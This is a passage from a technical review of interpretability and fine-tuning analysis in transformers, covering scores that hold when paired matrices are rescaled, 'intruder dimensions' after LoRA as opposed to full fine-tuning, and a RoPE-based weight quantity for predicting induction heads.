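These rescalings are partly artificial, since Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance the norms of the paired matrices in eight released models. But even mild rescaling of the value and output matrices changed accuracy after pruning by 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task, though by less than one point on a sentiment task.

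Removing a head and measuring the change in the model's outputs gave the same top three heads in all 66 audits. So did multiplying the length of each gradient by the length of the corresponding weights, which cancels c, and balancing the two matrices first. Cancelling c isn't enough for a general S, which can also mix coordinates. Kim therefore derives a score from the gradient G of the loss with respect to the product itself. For an OV product, it is

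‖P_O G + G P_V − P_O G P_V‖

where P_O and P_V project onto the spaces the head writes to and reads from. None of these matrices depends on the choice of factors. Such a score can still be a poor guide to pruning. Kim notes that balanced gradients made both versions of a model select the same heads, but removing those heads could still harm accuracy.

### Intruder dimensions after fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is harder because fine-tuning changes the function the model computes. We have to determine how much of the change in the singular vectors reflects the new function rather than an ambiguity in the decomposition.

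Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing the old matrix W₀ and training a small addition to it. The new matrix is W₀ + γBA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, r is small and γ is a fixed scale. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared each of the top ten left singular vectors of the new matrix with all those of W₀. They call a new vector an intruder dimension if its largest cosine with any old vector is below a threshold. LoRA models based on RoBERTa and LLaMA2-7B had many intruders, while models fine-tuned by updating every weight had almost none in the top ten, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9.

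Models with more intruders tended to forget more, meaning they performed worse on the original training data or on unrelated tasks. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971 across RoBERTa runs and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B.

**Signs.** The printed definition uses the cosine without an absolute value. If the software flipped the sign of an unchanged vector, that vector would have a cosine of −1 with its old version and 0 with every other old vector, so it would count as an intruder. One of the paper's captions mentions absolute cosines, so the code probably avoided this problem. *Beyond LoRA* (2026), which also counts intruders, includes the absolute value in its formula.

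The old left singular vectors of a square matrix span the whole space, so every new vector is a mixture of old ones. Low cosines mean only that the mixture is spread over many of them. Shuttleworth and colleagues show that an even mixture of n old vectors has a cosine of 1/√n with each, so with a threshold of 0.5, an even mixture of five counts as an intruder. A random mixture typically needs about 17 vectors before its largest cosine falls below 0.5, because one old vector usually has a larger weight than the others by chance. Rotation alone, within a cluster of that size, could therefore produce an apparent intruder.

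Gaps at the top of the spectrum tend to be wider than those in the bulk, which makes this less likely for the top ten, but they aren't wide enough to rule it out by theorem. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, checked Wedin's condition in 9,840 scans of layers from seven models, and the LoRA update was too large relative to the gaps in every scan. Since Wedin's bound covers the worst case, failing the condition doesn't show that the vectors rotated.

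Two results in Shuttleworth and colleagues' paper are hard to explain by rotation alone. First, an intruder's singular value grew during training, and the vector moved up the ranking. Rotation inside a cluster would keep the value within the cluster's narrow range. Second, they compared shrinking the top intruder's term in each matrix with shrinking a neighbouring old term of similar singular value. In LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics with r = 256, reducing the intruders to 30% of their size removed 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In RoBERTa, shrinking the neighbouring old terms increased forgetting. If intruders were mixtures of old vectors in the same cluster, shrinking them should have done similar harm.

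This evidence covers only the top intruder in each matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues also varied the threshold, the number of vectors they examined and the random seed, but they don't report checking the gaps between singular values or comparing spans. When they counted intruders across the whole matrix instead of the top ten vectors, a LLaMA2-7B model with full fine-tuning on code had about as many as the LoRA versions. They attribute this to the large difference between code and ordinary text. Mixing among singular vectors in the crowded bulk would produce the same result, so a count over the whole matrix is poor evidence of new directions.

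### When a new direction appears

Xie and Alanwar explain how a real intruder can arise. Suppose the update adds a single term θuvᵀ whose directions have no special relation to the old singular vectors. In 4096 dimensions, u typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with each old vector. As with a learned term added to random noise, a new singular value appears beyond the old ones only if θ exceeds a critical strength, and its singular vector then partly aligns with u. The critical strength depends on the whole spectrum of the old matrix and can be computed before fine-tuning.

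When 18 LoRA updates were scaled up and down, the formula predicted the point where the first intruder appeared to within a factor of two in 82.2% of layers. Assigning every layer the median threshold of its own adapter does slightly better, at 83%, but needs the scans that the formula is meant to replace. The formula did better at separating layers with intruders from those without. Given one layer of each kind, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

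They also built artificial updates of equal total size for about 24 matrices of a Qwen model. An update concentrated in one random direction produced intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength, while updates aligned with the top old singular vectors produced none at any strength. This is some evidence that disturbing the top vectors alone doesn't create intruders, but only if the aligned updates also mixed those vectors. Adding more of u₁v₁ᵀ, for example, changes a singular value without rotating any singular vector.

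Full fine-tuning spreads its update over hundreds of directions. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the update's strongest new component was typically less than 1% of the critical strength, which explains why Shuttleworth and colleagues found so few intruder dimensions in fully fine-tuned models. Full fine-tuning is therefore not a matched control for rotation, because a LoRA update concentrates much more of its strength in a few directions.

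A more direct check would compare a new vector's overlaps with the old vectors across the spectrum. If the vector has only rotated inside a cluster, nearly all its squared length lies in old vectors with similar singular values, whereas a new direction's squared length is spread over the whole spectrum. Xie and Alanwar's method already computes the exact overlap of each new vector with every old one, so this check would need little extra work.

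Other papers compare spans instead of individual vectors. *VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2025) keeps enough of the leading old left singular vectors to cover a chosen share of the squared singular values, and counts a new direction as an intruder if little of its squared length lies in their span. Rotation within the span then has no effect, though the result still depends on where the span is cut off. Wang et al. chose spans because reordering a network's neurons changes the cosines without changing its function. But ordinary fine-tuning keeps the neurons in order, so this problem doesn't arise there, and reordering only one of the two networks would generally change its span too.

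*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) measures principal angles between sets of singular vectors but keeps all the vectors. For a square matrix of full rank, both sets then span the whole space, so every principal angle is zero however far the individual vectors have turned. The angles are informative only if the comparison is limited to the leading singular vectors, up to a gap in the singular values.

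The number of intruders in a value matrix can also depend on how each head's OV product is factored. Multiplying a head's W_V by 100 and dividing its W_O by 100, in the models from before and after fine-tuning, doesn't change the functions they compute. But that head would then probably supply all of the top ten singular vectors of the layer's combined value matrix, so the number of intruders in the top ten would reflect only that head. Counting intruders in each head's OV product avoids this.

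### Predicting induction heads from the weights

Invariant quantities can be useful for more than avoiding mistakes. One example is the comparison of QK products at different distances that Bento used to look for induction heads in RoPE models. With R_Δ as the RoPE rotation at distance Δ, the quantity is

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ(R_Δ − I)W_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖²

for distances that double from 1 up to the model's context length. In a simple case where a head uses one pair of coordinates equally in all directions, a rotation by angle φ contributes 2 − 2cos φ. A pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token contributes only 0.01 at a distance of 100 tokens. One that turns by 1 radian per token contributes 0.92 at a distance of one token.

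The remaining freedom in a RoPE model's query and key matrices does not affect ρ. Neither does multiplying either matrix by a number or rotating the stream.

Bento then scored each head's induction behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens and compared the scores with ρ.

| Model | Rank correlation with ρ | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
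| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The negative correlation makes sense, because an induction head attends based on matching content, wherever it occurs. But ρ only narrows the search for induction heads, since the lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads still includes about 300. Bento doesn't report whether the correlation holds within a layer, so depth could explain part of it.

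As a practical test, Bento applied YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, only to the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest ρ. This raised perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 12.92, while applying YaRN to all heads raised it to 19.37. Changing a random half of the heads might also have raised perplexity less than changing all of them, but Bento doesn't report that comparison.

ρ can still change without changing the head's attention, because the softmax ignores a number added to all of a query's scores. Suppose all tokens have the same component along some stream direction b. Adding a term abᵀ to the QK product then adds the same amount to every score of a given query, provided that the term uses coordinate pairs that hardly rotate. If the original product and its change with distance both have norm 3, the ratio for that distance is 1. Adding a perpendicular term of norm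 4 raises the squared norm in the denominator from 9 to 25, so the ratio falls to 0.36 while the head attends as before.

Bento acknowledges this shift and argues that weight decay discourages large components that don't affect the output. That is plausible, but the size of the effect in the four models is unknown. One could estimate it by averaging the stream vectors each head receives over a sample of text, removing that average direction from the key side, and computing ρ again. The calculation would then need a small amount of data.
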